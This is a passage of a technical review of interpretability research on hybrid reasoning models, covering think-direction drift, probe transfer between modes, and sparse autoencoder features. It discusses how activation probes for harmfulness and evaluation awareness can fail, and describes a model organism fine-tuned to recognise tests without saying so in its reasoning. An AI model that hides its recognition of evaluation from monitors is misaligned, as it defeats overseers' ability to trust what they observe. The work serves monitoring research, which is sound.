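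The experiment covered DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. Gemini's lowest setting is minimal thinking rather than none. Only the Qwen and DeepSeek models ran with the answer already begun. GPT-5.5, without access to the model's name or the condition, judged whether the text before the final answer contained at least one step of inference. On a sample of 600 outputs, five human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on average. This measure is more convincing than the three-way labels above because its definition doesn't depend on a thinking block.

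| Type of answer | Visible inference, thinking off | Visible inference, strict instruction | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, answer already begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% | 83.8% | 32.8% |

The accuracy columns show averages over the four models that ran in both conditions. The open-ended questions were mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, and nearly every answer to them contained visible reasoning with thinking off. Even under the strict instruction, 62% of these answers still contained it, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points in the five models that can turn thinking off completely. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell almost not at all under the same instruction.

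Some of this difference comes from the format of the answer, because it appears even when the underlying questions are the same. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B showed its reasoning on 87.0% of a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. When the researchers rewrote these as questions about whether a proposed answer was correct, the rate fell to 36.9%, with almost no change in accuracy. The subject also matters. On four-option questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the same model showed inference in 4.1% of humanities answers and 59.7% of science and mathematics answers.

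Two experiments with identical thinking-off settings can therefore produce very different text, so a probe applied to the generated tokens might be reading mostly bare answers in one and mostly derivations in the other. Harmful requests are usually open-ended, but refusing one doesn't require a derivation. None of the six benchmarks includes harmful requests, so the rate of visible reasoning in refusals could be anywhere in this range.

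### The think direction and the distance between the modes

All these measures depend on what the model writes. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, looked at activations, using Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and another hybrid, MiniCPM4.1-8B. Each model answered 120 competition mathematics problems 16 times in each mode. For each problem, the researchers averaged the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens the model generated, and then averaged over problems. If $\bar h_T$ is the result for thinking mode and $\bar h_N$ the result for non-thinking mode, the think direction is

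$$v = \bar h_T - \bar h_N$$

The paper calls this the leakage vector. Engagement is how far the non-thinking average lies along it:

$$\pi = \bar h_N \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

To track changes during training, Liu and Honavar divide the change in engagement by the length of the original $v$:

$$\Delta\pi = \frac{\pi_{\text{after}} - \pi_{\text{before}}}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

On this scale, the released model's non-thinking mode is at 0 and its thinking mode is at 1. The direction is fairly stable, since an estimate from 120 different problems had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the original.

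At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, the two averages are 11.3 degrees apart (cosine 0.98). Their lengths are 72.3 and 77.0, and the vector between them has length 15.4, about a fifth of either. The angle is small partly because the two averages share a large component, so it is a poor measure of how much the remaining difference matters.

Liu and Honavar therefore tested what the difference does. They ran the models with thinking off and added a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream at layer 20, at every generated token. The results for Qwen3-8B are below. Reasoning markers are words typical of the models' own thinking blocks.

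| Condition | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Reasoning markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 17.8% | 4,268 | 3.1 |
| Non-thinking, plus 0.5 × $v$ | 23.1% | 4,940 | 5.6 |
| Non-thinking, plus 1 × $v$ | 33.5% | 6,850 | 10.3 |
| Non-thinking, plus 2 × $v$ | 45.1% | 14,587 | 17.8 |
| Thinking | 55.7% | 17,782 | 18.3 |

At the best strength, steering recovered about 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes in all three models. Adding a similar control direction, computed from only the final-answer part of the thinking-mode responses, left Qwen3-8B at 15.9% and halved the length of its answers, so the gain was specific to the direction that included the reasoning.

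The steered model's answers grew to more than three times their normal length and contained nearly as many reasoning markers as in thinking mode. So the vector seems to recover the accuracy by making the model start writing a chain of thought in its answer, and there is no sign that it makes the model think silently. Adding exactly one $v$, which should close the average gap between the modes at that layer, recovered only 41% of the accuracy gap in Qwen3-8B. The modes must therefore differ in ways that a constant shift in one direction doesn't reproduce.

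Another problem is that the average used to compute $v$ picks up differences in content along with any difference in mode. Thinking-mode tokens include false starts and second thoughts, while non-thinking tokens are mostly tidy solution steps. The researchers confirmed that the text matters by feeding the steered answers back through the model without steering. The activations were still shifted along $v$, including in layers before the one where they had added the vector.

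### The same text in both modes

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by holding the text fixed. They took Qwen3's non-thinking answers to 90 AIME problems and fed each answer to the model twice, once after a thinking prompt and once after a non-thinking prompt. Their think direction is the average difference in the model's activations between the two runs, so it reflects only the change in prompt.

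Given identical text, the two modes make very similar predictions after the first token of the response. The researchers measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same. It was 17 to 20 nats for the first token, so the modes almost completely disagreed about how to begin, but it averaged 0.02 to 0.03 nats over the following tokens. The switch therefore mostly affects how the response starts, and the model then continues in whichever style it began. The small differences can still add up over thousands of tokens. The text used in the comparison also all came from non-thinking mode, so the modes might disagree more about how to continue a real chain of thought.

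The remaining influence of the mode marker reaches the answer through a small number of attention heads, the components that let a token use information from earlier tokens. In Qwen3-8B, Zhu and colleagues picked the 5% of heads (58 of 1,152) that attend most to the empty thinking block, four tokens that mark the thinking as finished. They then stopped the response tokens from attending to the block through those heads. This moved the activations 78% of the way toward thinking mode along the think direction, compared with 3% for a random 5% of heads. The model therefore stays in non-thinking mode partly because the response tokens continue to attend to the empty block through these heads.

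This suggests that, for a probe on generated text, much of the difference between modes will come from what the model has written, and a smaller part from the marker. The evidence is indirect, because a model can make similar predictions in both modes while its activations differ along the probe's direction.

### Training moves the non-thinking mode

Developers often train hybrids further with thinking off, hoping for better answers without the cost of long reasoning. Liu and Honavar did this with supervised fine-tuning, self-distillation and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same question. They then measured where both modes had ended up. For Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO:

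| Measure | Released model | After 200 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, thinking off | 17.8% | 44.7% | 47.2% |
| Movement of the non-thinking average | – | 53% | 66% |
| Movement of the thinking average | – | 6% | 10% |
| Angle between the averages | 11.3° | 6.7° | 5.5° |

Each movement is given as a share of the original distance between the modes. Almost all the movement was on the non-thinking side, and nearly all of it was toward thinking mode. This matches the fine-tuning experiment on outputs, where adding the second mode barely changed how the model reasoned with thinking on.

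The drift also accounted for much of the improvement. Liu and Honavar subtracted $\Delta\pi \, v$ from the trained models' activations at every generated token, which returns average engagement to its original level. Across nine checkpoints, this removed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gained in training. The 500-step model in the table fell from 47.2% to 34.9%, losing 42% of its gain, while subtracting its drift along a random direction left it at 45.5%. Two MiniCPM checkpoints had drifted the other way and become less accurate. Adding $v$ to undo their drift raised their accuracy by 1.7 points each, which suggests that the intervention does not simply damage the model.

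The intervention did do some damage, however, and the highest figure, 79%, is the least reliable. It comes from a self-distilled Qwen3-8B checkpoint in which the share of answers stuck in repetition rose from 4.8% to 28.2% during the intervention. The other eight checkpoints range from 42% to 63%. Across the checkpoints, 91% of the accuracy loss remained when only answers that ended normally were counted, so repetition can't explain most of it. The nine checkpoints were selected from fifteen because they had both improved and drifted toward thinking mode. None of the other six had improved by more than 4 points, so the selection left out no examples of a large gain without the drift.

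Zhu and colleagues found the same drift with their fixed-text method, but it was less closely aligned with the think direction. After reinforcement learning with thinking off, Qwen3-8B's activations had shifted by 0.56 of the distance between the modes along the think direction, and by 0.58 of that distance at right angles to it. The cosine between the whole shift and the think direction was 0.70, compared with 0.95 for the two Qwen3-8B checkpoints that Liu and Honavar trained with GRPO. In smaller models, the shift along the think direction was 0.40 (4B) and 0.21 (1.7B) of the distance between the modes.

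The difference in method probably explains much of this disagreement. A trained model writes more reasoning, and the first study computed its direction partly from reasoning text, so the extra reasoning alone would move the model's average along that direction. Fixing the text removes this effect and leaves the change in how the model processes the same words. The studies also used different training set-ups and different but neighbouring layers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

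The second study's interventions suggest that no single direction captures the part of the mode difference that matters here. While the trained Qwen3-8B generated answers, Zhu and colleagues continually replaced part of its activations with those of the original model reading the same tokens. Replacing an eight-dimensional subspace, which combined the think direction with seven other directions in which the modes differ most, removed 75% of the accuracy gain. Replacing the think direction alone removed 22%, no more than replacing a control subspace that wasn't built from the difference between modes. Each condition had only 180 answers, so the 22% loss, or 5 points of accuracy, is about the size of the sampling error, while the 75% loss is well outside it. A team that tracked only the think direction could therefore miss much of what training had changed.

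When the researchers tripled the weight changes from training and ran the model with thinking off, 51% of its answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed the block. This is evidence that the gain comes from thinking mode. Across all the enlarged updates they tried, the marker typically appeared 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in real thinking mode. Accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with 74% for the original model with thinking on.

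The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, but correct answers to a given question were slightly more like thinking-mode text than wrong ones, by about 3 percentile points. A single training step on these rewards moved the activations toward thinking mode, and shuffling the rewards among the answers to each question removed the effect. If written reasoning helps the model answer correctly, training that rewards correct answers will tend to bring it back even with thinking switched off. Adhinarta and colleagues' earlier result, in which self-distillation passed thinking-mode behaviour to the model with thinking off, is consistent with this explanation.

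### What this means for a fitted instrument

How much a model still reasons with thinking switched off depends on the model, the kind of question and any training since release. A study that reports results for non-thinking mode should at least give the length of the answers and how many contain visible working. Where activations are available, engagement along the think direction also gives a rough measure of how far the model has moved toward thinking mode.

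The drift also means that training can make a finding about non-thinking mode out of date while the same finding about thinking mode still holds. Suppose a probe averages over the generated tokens, and thinking mode raises its scores by one standard deviation in the released model. A team sets the probe's threshold with thinking off, at a 5% false alarm rate. If training then moves the non-thinking average 63% of the way along the think direction, roughly as it did in Qwen3-8B after 500 steps, the scores of harmless requests rise by 0.63 standard deviations and the false alarm rate reaches about 16%. For a team that had set its threshold with thinking on, the rate would rise only from 5% to 6%, even if the thinking average's whole 10% movement raised the scores.

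Training can change a probe's readings before the mode marker, but only by the same amount in both modes. The layer also matters. In Qwen3-8B, Zhu and colleagues found no drift along the think direction in the first ten layers. The drift appeared only at layers 12 to 14.

The false-alarm figures are only an illustration, because neither study fitted a probe before training and applied it afterwards. A stable average doesn't guarantee a stable direction for a particular property, such as harmfulness. All the activation measurements come from competition mathematics and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest movements come from averages over tokens with different content. Neither study tested whether the drift affected refusals. Both trained models only with thinking off, and training with thinking on might well move the thinking average instead.

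## Probes tested with and without reasoning

A probe tests transfer more directly than a distance between averages does, because a researcher can fit it to one property in one mode and run it unchanged in the other. A limited search found no study that does this in a hybrid model for deception, harmfulness, evaluation awareness, correctness or any other property. Such a study may exist, but for now the evidence comes from work on related questions.

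Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, come closest to testing whether a probe carries over between modes. They read the same property before and after a model's reasoning, apparently with the same probe, but only with thinking on. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, ran one hybrid model in both modes but fitted a new probe in each. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, also used both modes but read different tokens in each.

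The remaining studies address the question less directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) moves probes from a model to a fine-tuned version of it, with thinking on in both. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) moves activations instead of probes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) fits probes to separately trained Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B.

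| Study, closest first | Same weights? | What differed | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and Goley | Yes | Reading position, before or after reasoning | Apparently reused |
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | Mode | Refitted |
| Shan and colleagues | Yes | Mode and reading position | Refitted |
| Donnelly and colleagues | No | Base model or fine-tuned version | Reused |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Yes | Prompt for reasoning or for a direct answer | Activations moved, no probe reused |
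| Nyandwi and colleagues | No | Thinking or Instruct model | Refitted |

### Equal scores on the prompt

Goel and colleagues built arithmetic problems that take two to four steps, with each step answered in its own turn of a conversation. In the corrupted versions, an earlier answer was wrong: off by one, ten times too large, in the wrong unit and so on. A linear probe had to detect whether the conversation contained such an error. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

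| Measure | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the error, last token (AUROC) | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Detecting the error, average over tokens (AUROC) | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| Predicting a failure caused by the error (AUROC) | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Right answers, clean problems | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| Right answers, corrupted problems | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Mean tokens generated, corrupted problems | 18.4 | 89.5 |

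The near-equal detection scores are weak evidence of transfer, even apart from the refitting. According to the methods section, the activations come from the prompt, which already contains the earlier turns with their errors. The Qwen3 template that Adhinarta and colleagues reproduce puts the empty thinking block after this text, so only the activations on the last few template tokens can differ between modes.

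Other numbers in the paper fit this explanation. Before the first layer, the last-token probe scored exactly 0.500, as it would if every prompt ended in the same template token. The two modes also had identical scores in two robustness checks. With whole problems held out of training, both scored 0.994. With one type of error held out, both scored 0.920 on off-by-one errors and 0.999 or 1.00 on the other four types. Probes fitted to different activations would be unlikely to agree that closely. However, an appendix figure plots probe scores over generated tokens, which leaves some doubt about where the averaged activations come from.

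Predicting failure is a different task because the label depends on the model's answers. Goel and colleagues counted a failure when the model answered the clean problem correctly and the corrupted one incorrectly. The probe predicted these failures at near chance in both modes, so a monitor that reliably detects a corrupted context could still be useless for detecting wrong answers.

However, the thinking-mode figure is based on very few cases. The percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, which would mean 11 right answers on clean problems and one on corrupted problems. At most 11 cases could then count as failures. With so few failures, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.50 is about ±0.18, so modest predictive power remains possible.

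The thinking condition may also be abnormal. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B averaged more than 4,000 tokens in the MATH500 runs described earlier, whereas Qwen3-4B averaged 89.5 here and was less accurate than with thinking off. A token limit that cut off the reasoning would explain both the low token count and the lower accuracy. Goel and colleagues instead suggest that thinking disrupts the output but leaves the internal encoding of the error intact. Their activations come from the prompt, before any reasoning, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

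### Signals that weaken once reasoning begins

Pradhan and Goley did read activations after the reasoning. They gave models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a customer retention rate. One source described a suitable statistical method in some versions and used technical jargon from an unrelated framework in others. Their probe for methodological style was the difference-in-means direction between these versions, which they computed in one subject area (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested in another.

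At the last token of the prompt, the average AUROC across subject areas was 0.83 in Qwen3-32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1 32B Think, a model with no non-thinking mode. At the first token after the reasoning, the averages were 0.64 and 0.71, respectively.

How to interpret this fall depends on whether Pradhan and Goley recomputed the direction at the later token. They write in their appendix that they extracted new activations there and "apply the same difference-of-means probe used at position B", where B is the end of the prompt. That sounds as if they reused the direction, but they could also have fitted a new one with the same method. If they reused it, methodological style might be just as readable after the reasoning, but along a different direction. If they fitted a new one, the information became harder to read at that token, or at least harder to read in a way that generalises across subjects.

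The choice of layer also favours the earlier position. Pradhan and Goley used layer 8 of 64 because the probe at the end of the prompt transferred best between subjects there, and another layer might suit the later token better. The evidence that scores fall is stronger in OLMo than in Qwen. Qwen's scores at the end of the prompt already ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 depending on the pair of subjects, and the 95% interval for their mean was 0.71 to 0.94. OLMo's interval was 0.87 to 0.96, well above 0.71.

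Pradhan and Goley describe the reasoning as eroding the signal. Another possible explanation is that the model no longer has to represent the source's style at that token. It can still attend to the original message, or to its own comments about it, so a weak reading at one token doesn't show that the information is gone.

Both measurements were made in thinking mode, but Qwen's thinking prompt ends before the point where the two modes differ, so the probe would also score 0.83 there in non-thinking mode. Its score just after the empty thinking block, the non-thinking counterpart of the token after the reasoning, has not been measured. A score still near 0.83 would suggest that the reasoning contributes to the drop, while a score already close to 0.64 would mean that moving to the start of the answer is enough to explain it.

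Donnelly and colleagues tracked evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, through the model's reasoning. They wanted to detect it when the model doesn't mention it. To get a label for each prompt, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to avoid discussing the evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. They then fitted ten linear probes on the original model and applied them to the fine-tuned one at 11 positions to test whether each could predict the sign before it appeared.

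The best probe was built from the original model's reasoning, sorted by whether it mentioned being tested. When applied just before the reasoning, this probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. The table compares it with one built by contrasting prompts that describe an evaluation with prompts that describe real use.

| Benchmark | Best probe, before reasoning | Best probe, start of reasoning | Contrast probe, before reasoning | Contrast probe, start of reasoning |
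|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.640 | 0.477 | 0.566 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.427 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.483 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.578 | 0.443 | 0.448 |

The BBH scores are suspect because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe's median falls to 0.527, and only WildChat shows a clear signal. Further into the reasoning, all the probes fell close to chance on WildChat and Triggers and ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 on EvalAwareBench. On BBH, some still reached about 0.70 late in the reasoning.

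Changing the position can also reverse a probe's result. On BBH, the contrast probe scored 0.931 just before the reasoning and 0.427 at its start. Donnelly and colleagues chose a layer separately for each position, so the layer may have changed too.

The original model often wrote that a question looked like a test, and Donnelly and colleagues deliberately trained it not to. A probe trained on text with such remarks may depend partly on the words, so an ordinary hybrid model in thinking mode might give a much stronger signal. The weak scores in the reasoning therefore show how probes perform when a model recognises a test but has learned not to write about it, not how they perform on reasoning in general.

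We also learn little about modes from the position where the probes did best. The paper labels it the assistant header, which comes before the mode marker in Qwen3.5's template. If the probe reads from that position, it would give each prompt the same score with thinking on or off. Each prompt's label could still change, since the model might use the sign on different prompts when it answers directly.

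The contrast direction worked much better for steering than for probing. On WildChat, where the probe performed at chance before the reasoning, steering toward evaluation raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering toward deployment lowered it to 0.9%. The steering acted on six layers at once, so it wasn't simply the reverse of probing, but the result shows that a poor probe score doesn't rule out a causal effect.

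### Properties that become easier to read

Reasoning can also make a property much easier to read if the model writes it down. Shan and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count records scattered through a long passage. The models listed the records one by one with thinking on, but gave a total immediately with it off.

A probe then estimated how many records the model had passed so far by matching each activation to the nearest class average. On 30 inputs of about 10,000 tokens with ten records each, where chance is 10%, it was right 98% of the time at the ends of the items in Qwen's reasoning and 46% of the time at the ends of the records in the non-thinking prompt.

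These figures compare the prompt with the reasoning as much as they compare the two modes. The records come before Qwen's mode marker, so their activations are the same in both modes, and the figure for them in thinking mode would also be 46%. The reasoning traces also had consecutively numbered items, so the classifier may have detected the written numbers.

Another experiment shows that written numbers can't be the whole explanation. Shan and colleagues used lists without numbers and copied the activations of a later item into an earlier one. Qwen then skipped ahead to the record after the later item in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. When the researchers copied in the earlier item's own activations as a control, Qwen skipped ahead in no trials and Gemma in two. The copied activations also contain the record's identity, so the models might be finding their place from the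 content rather than from a count.

The start of the answer allows a fairer comparison between modes, but the two modes produce the answer differently. With thinking on, Shan and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed and zeroed the activations of the original records. Accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Zeroing the activations of the reasoning cut accuracy to 1% and 15%. In non-thinking mode, the answer depends on attention heads that attend to the records in the prompt. Disabling these heads changed Qwen's count by an average of 54.5% of the true total, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

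A probe for the count at the start of the answer might therefore work in one mode and fail in the other, even though the model needs the same number in both. The probe would transfer if both routes led to the same representation, which is also possible. The main text doesn't report a test of this, but it does report how well the classifiers transfer between topics within each mode. Shan and colleagues fitted them on passages about cities and applied them unchanged to passages about flowers. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points in Qwen and 15 in Gemma without thinking, and by 2 and 0 with thinking. If this holds for other properties, a probe fitted after reasoning may depend less on the content of its training examples than one fitted on direct answers.

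Mehrafarin and Konstas found that a model can sometimes use activations from a chain of thought when it answers directly. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which aren't hybrids, one prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and another asking only for the answer. They then copied individual activations from the reasoning into the last token of the direct prompt. On average, 17% of the copied activations in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen made the direct run produce the correct answer.

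Probes trained on the reasoning activations predicted whether an activation would do this, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in LLaMA and 0.80 in Qwen. A probe trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings for each model. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested these probes only on reasoning activations, so the results don't show that a probe trained on reasoning also works on direct answers.

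For each question, the researchers also built a direction from the average successful activation minus half the average unsuccessful one, and turned the direct prompt's last activation to point along it. LLaMA's accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, higher than the 69% it achieved by reasoning, and Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%. But building each direction requires the correct answer, which the researchers used to sort the activations. They also made the change near the end of the network (layer 29 of 32 in LLaMA), where an activation may largely determine the next word. When they averaged the directions over a task, accuracy returned to about the direct-answer level, at 46% for LLaMA and 50% for Qwen. These results don't provide a general direction that a monitor could use on new questions.

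The modes may also differ in how often a property of the generated text occurs. Nyandwi and colleagues labelled reasoning behaviours in the responses of 15 models. Self-correction appeared in 21–55% of responses from thinking models, depending on the benchmark, and in 3–15% of those from the comparison models. Their probes detected several of these behaviours above chance in the two Qwen3-4B checkpoints, but the checkpoints were trained separately, so the results cannot support a conclusion about modes.

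Even if a probe transfers perfectly, a larger share of its alarms will be false in the mode where self-corrections are rarer. For example, a probe might catch 64% of self-corrections and wrongly flag 5% of other responses in both modes. If 40% of thinking responses and 8% of direct responses contain a self-correction, 90% of its alarms would be correct in thinking mode, compared with 53% in non-thinking mode.

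### Probes that read the format

A high score in both modes would be convincing only if the probe detected the intended property. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports probes that detected the format of the task instead. The paper uses "reasoning modes" to mean deduction, induction and abduction, not thinking and non-thinking, and the researchers kept thinking off throughout.

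A linear probe at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-14B classified questions as deductive, inductive or abductive with 100% accuracy, using 250 questions of each kind. But each kind came from a different dataset, and a probe trained to identify the dataset also scored 100%. The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four, but the probe still separated deductive from inductive questions almost perfectly when the abductive ones were removed, so differences in wording and subject matter were enough to tell them apart.

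Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the dataset, the number of options and the response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the probe had detected only format, but the test does not establish this. Each kind of reasoning corresponds exactly to one dataset, so removing the dataset also removes the kind of reasoning, and accuracy has to fall to chance whether or not the model represents kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal. The safer conclusion is that the 100% score provided no evidence about whether the model represents kinds of reasoning.

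Differences in format between harmful and harmless requests are a particular problem for a transfer test because switching modes doesn't change the request. Suppose the harmful requests in a training set are short commands from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones are long messages from chat logs. A probe that detects length would work in both modes, and its developers would wrongly conclude that their harmfulness probe transfers. A probe trained on generated text could instead detect harmfulness partly from the typical opening of a refusal, and fail in thinking mode because the reasoning opens differently, even if the model represents harmfulness identically in both modes.

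Pradhan and Goley's checks were more informative because they removed one nuisance variable at a time. Prompt length alone separated their two kinds of method description with an AUROC of 0.81 within subject areas. After they removed the length direction from OLMo's activations, the probe still averaged 0.79 across subjects, down from 0.92. Removing the density of technical terms raised Qwen's average from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered OLMo's only from 0.92 to 0.89. A nuisance variable can therefore hide transfer as well as falsely suggest it. They ran these checks at the end of the prompt, not at the later token where the scores fell. If the models reasoned longer about one kind of method than the other, the effect of reasoning length would also need to be removed at that later token.

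Their work also shows why a transfer study should report the raw AUROC. In one experiment, they showed each model a single statistical claim and trained probes to separate valid figures from impossible ones. A probe trained on public health claims had an AUROC of 0.00 on venture capital claims because it ranked every valid claim on the wrong side of every impossible one. The paper reports this as a separability of 1.00, which is the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. That measure is reasonable for testing whether the information is present, but a monitor using this probe would rank the venture capital claims backwards.

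### How to run a clean test

A clean test would run one hybrid model on the same set of requests in both modes, using the official template. Each harmful request would have a harmless partner from the same source, similar in length and wording. All versions of a request, and all reasoning sampled from it, would stay together in either the training set or the test set. Labels for behaviour, such as whether the model complied or lied, would come from the same run as the activations.

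Write $A_{N \to T}$ for the AUROC of a probe trained in non-thinking mode and tested in thinking mode, and likewise for the other combinations. The cost of reusing the old probe instead of fitting a new one is

$$A_{T \to T} - A_{N \to T}$$

and the change in how readable the property is overall is

$$A_{T \to T} - A_{N \to N}$$

A study needs all three numbers to separate these effects. Training a probe in thinking mode and testing it in non-thinking mode would show whether transfer is equally good in both directions. The study should also test the old alarm threshold, which none of these figures cover.

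The test should apply the probe at three or more positions. In Qwen3, scores at the end of the request must match between modes, so a difference there would reveal a bug. The token just after the thinking block is the fairest place to compare modes, because the surrounding template is the same whether the block is empty or full. Readings at several points in the reasoning would show when a signal weakens, although they have no counterpart in non-thinking mode. The researcher should choose the layer using only data from the mode in which the probe was trained, or report results for every layer.

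If the probe failed after the thinking block, two extra conditions would help to find out why:

| Condition | Mode marker | Text before the reading position |
|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Off | Empty thinking block |
| Thinking | On | The model's own reasoning |
| Borrowed reasoning | On | Reasoning of similar length about another request |
| Moved reasoning | Off | The model's own reasoning, copied into the visible answer |

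Borrowed reasoning is as long as the original but has different content. When the original reasoning is moved instead, its content stays the same but the marker changes, and the researcher would read the activations where that reasoning ends. Both are unfamiliar inputs for the model, so if the probe failed only in these conditions, the result would be hard to interpret.

A simple classifier given only the written text is another useful baseline. If it predicts the label from the reasoning as well as the probe does, the probe may be detecting the model's stated conclusion, and a team could monitor the text instead. This baseline is also useful for direct answers, because Wang and colleagues found that most of Qwen3's non-thinking answers to mathematics and science questions included written working.

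The sample has to be large enough to detect a realistic drop in AUROC. With 50 positive and 50 negative requests, an AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so a drop to 0.85 could go undetected. With 200 of each, the margin is about 0.03. Sampling the reasoning several times for each request helps average out its randomness, but those samples don't count as separate requests.

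## Sparse autoencoder features in the two modes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so unlike a probe, it isn't limited to properties that a researcher has already thought of. In principle, it could show which features a model uses in both modes and which in only one. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt at this in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*. They found large differences between the modes, but trained a separate SAE for each, which makes most of those differences very hard to interpret.

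### A separate dictionary for each mode

Cheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its much larger R1 model. The distilled model isn't a hybrid, and they got direct answers through forced suppression, by keeping the thinking block empty.

They ran the model on DeepMath-103K, a set of 103,000 mathematics problems, and recorded the residual stream at layer 13. They then trained one SAE on 108 million tokens from thinking mode and another on 65 million tokens from the suppressed condition. Each SAE has 65,536 features and, after an early warm-up, represents every token with 20 of them.

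The researchers compared the two modes on three sets of competition problems. They picked the 20 features with the highest total activation in each mode, found the 100 strongest activations among these features on each problem set, and counted how many came from each feature.

| Problem set | Share from feature 4416, thinking | Share from feature 10770, thinking suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (40 problems) | 82% | 37% |
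| Medium (60 problems) | 96% | 83% |
| Hard (503 problems) | 100% | 100% |

Feature 4416 is active on text showing trial and error, such as "Wait, let's see", and on intermediate calculations. Feature 10770 is active mostly on LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking mode follows a stable pathway at every difficulty, while the suppressed model draws on different features for different problems.

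The difference in size between the problem sets could produce the same trend. The hard set has more than twelve times as many problems as the easy one, so the same 100 places are filled from far more tokens. Suppose feature 10770 has the highest peak but reaches it only about once per problem. It would then fill about 40 places on the easy set and all 100 on the hard set, even if the model handled every problem in the same way. Drawing the same number of tokens from each set would have ruled this out.

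The paper also describes thinking mode as sparser, because its top 20 features have a lower average activation (9.0 versus 11.7 in non-thinking mode) and a higher peak (about 75 versus 60). But both SAEs use 20 features per token by design, so neither mode can be sparser in the usual sense of having fewer active features.

### Suppressing three thinking features

Cheng and colleagues then took the three features with the highest total activation on easy problems in thinking mode, and reduced their activations by 10% to 100% while the model was writing its reasoning.

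| Change from the normal model | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "wait" or "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX formulas, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Responses that still gave a boxed answer | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length of output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Lexical diversity | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Feature 28634 had the largest effect on most measures, although none of the 100 strongest activations at any difficulty came from it. Its total effect must come from being active often, so peak activation is a poor guide to which features matter.

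Cheng and colleagues infer that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features, and that the model compensates for the disruption by writing more. A simpler explanation is that the model got stuck in loops. If it repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, it never leaves the thinking block or writes a boxed answer, whatever the suppressed feature represents. Lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, also tends to fall as a text gets longer.

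The researchers report no control in which they suppressed a random feature of similar size. They also don't specify whether they kept the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and losing that part could damage the text by itself. Most importantly, they suppressed features only during thinking, so the experiment can't show whether the same features matter for direct answers.

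### Why different numbers need not mean different features

A feature's number is only its position in a list, and each training run orders the list differently, so feature 4416 in one dictionary and feature 10770 in the other could point in the same direction. The cosine similarity between their decoder vectors (the vectors an SAE adds together to rebuild an activation) would be a quick first check, but the paper doesn't report it.

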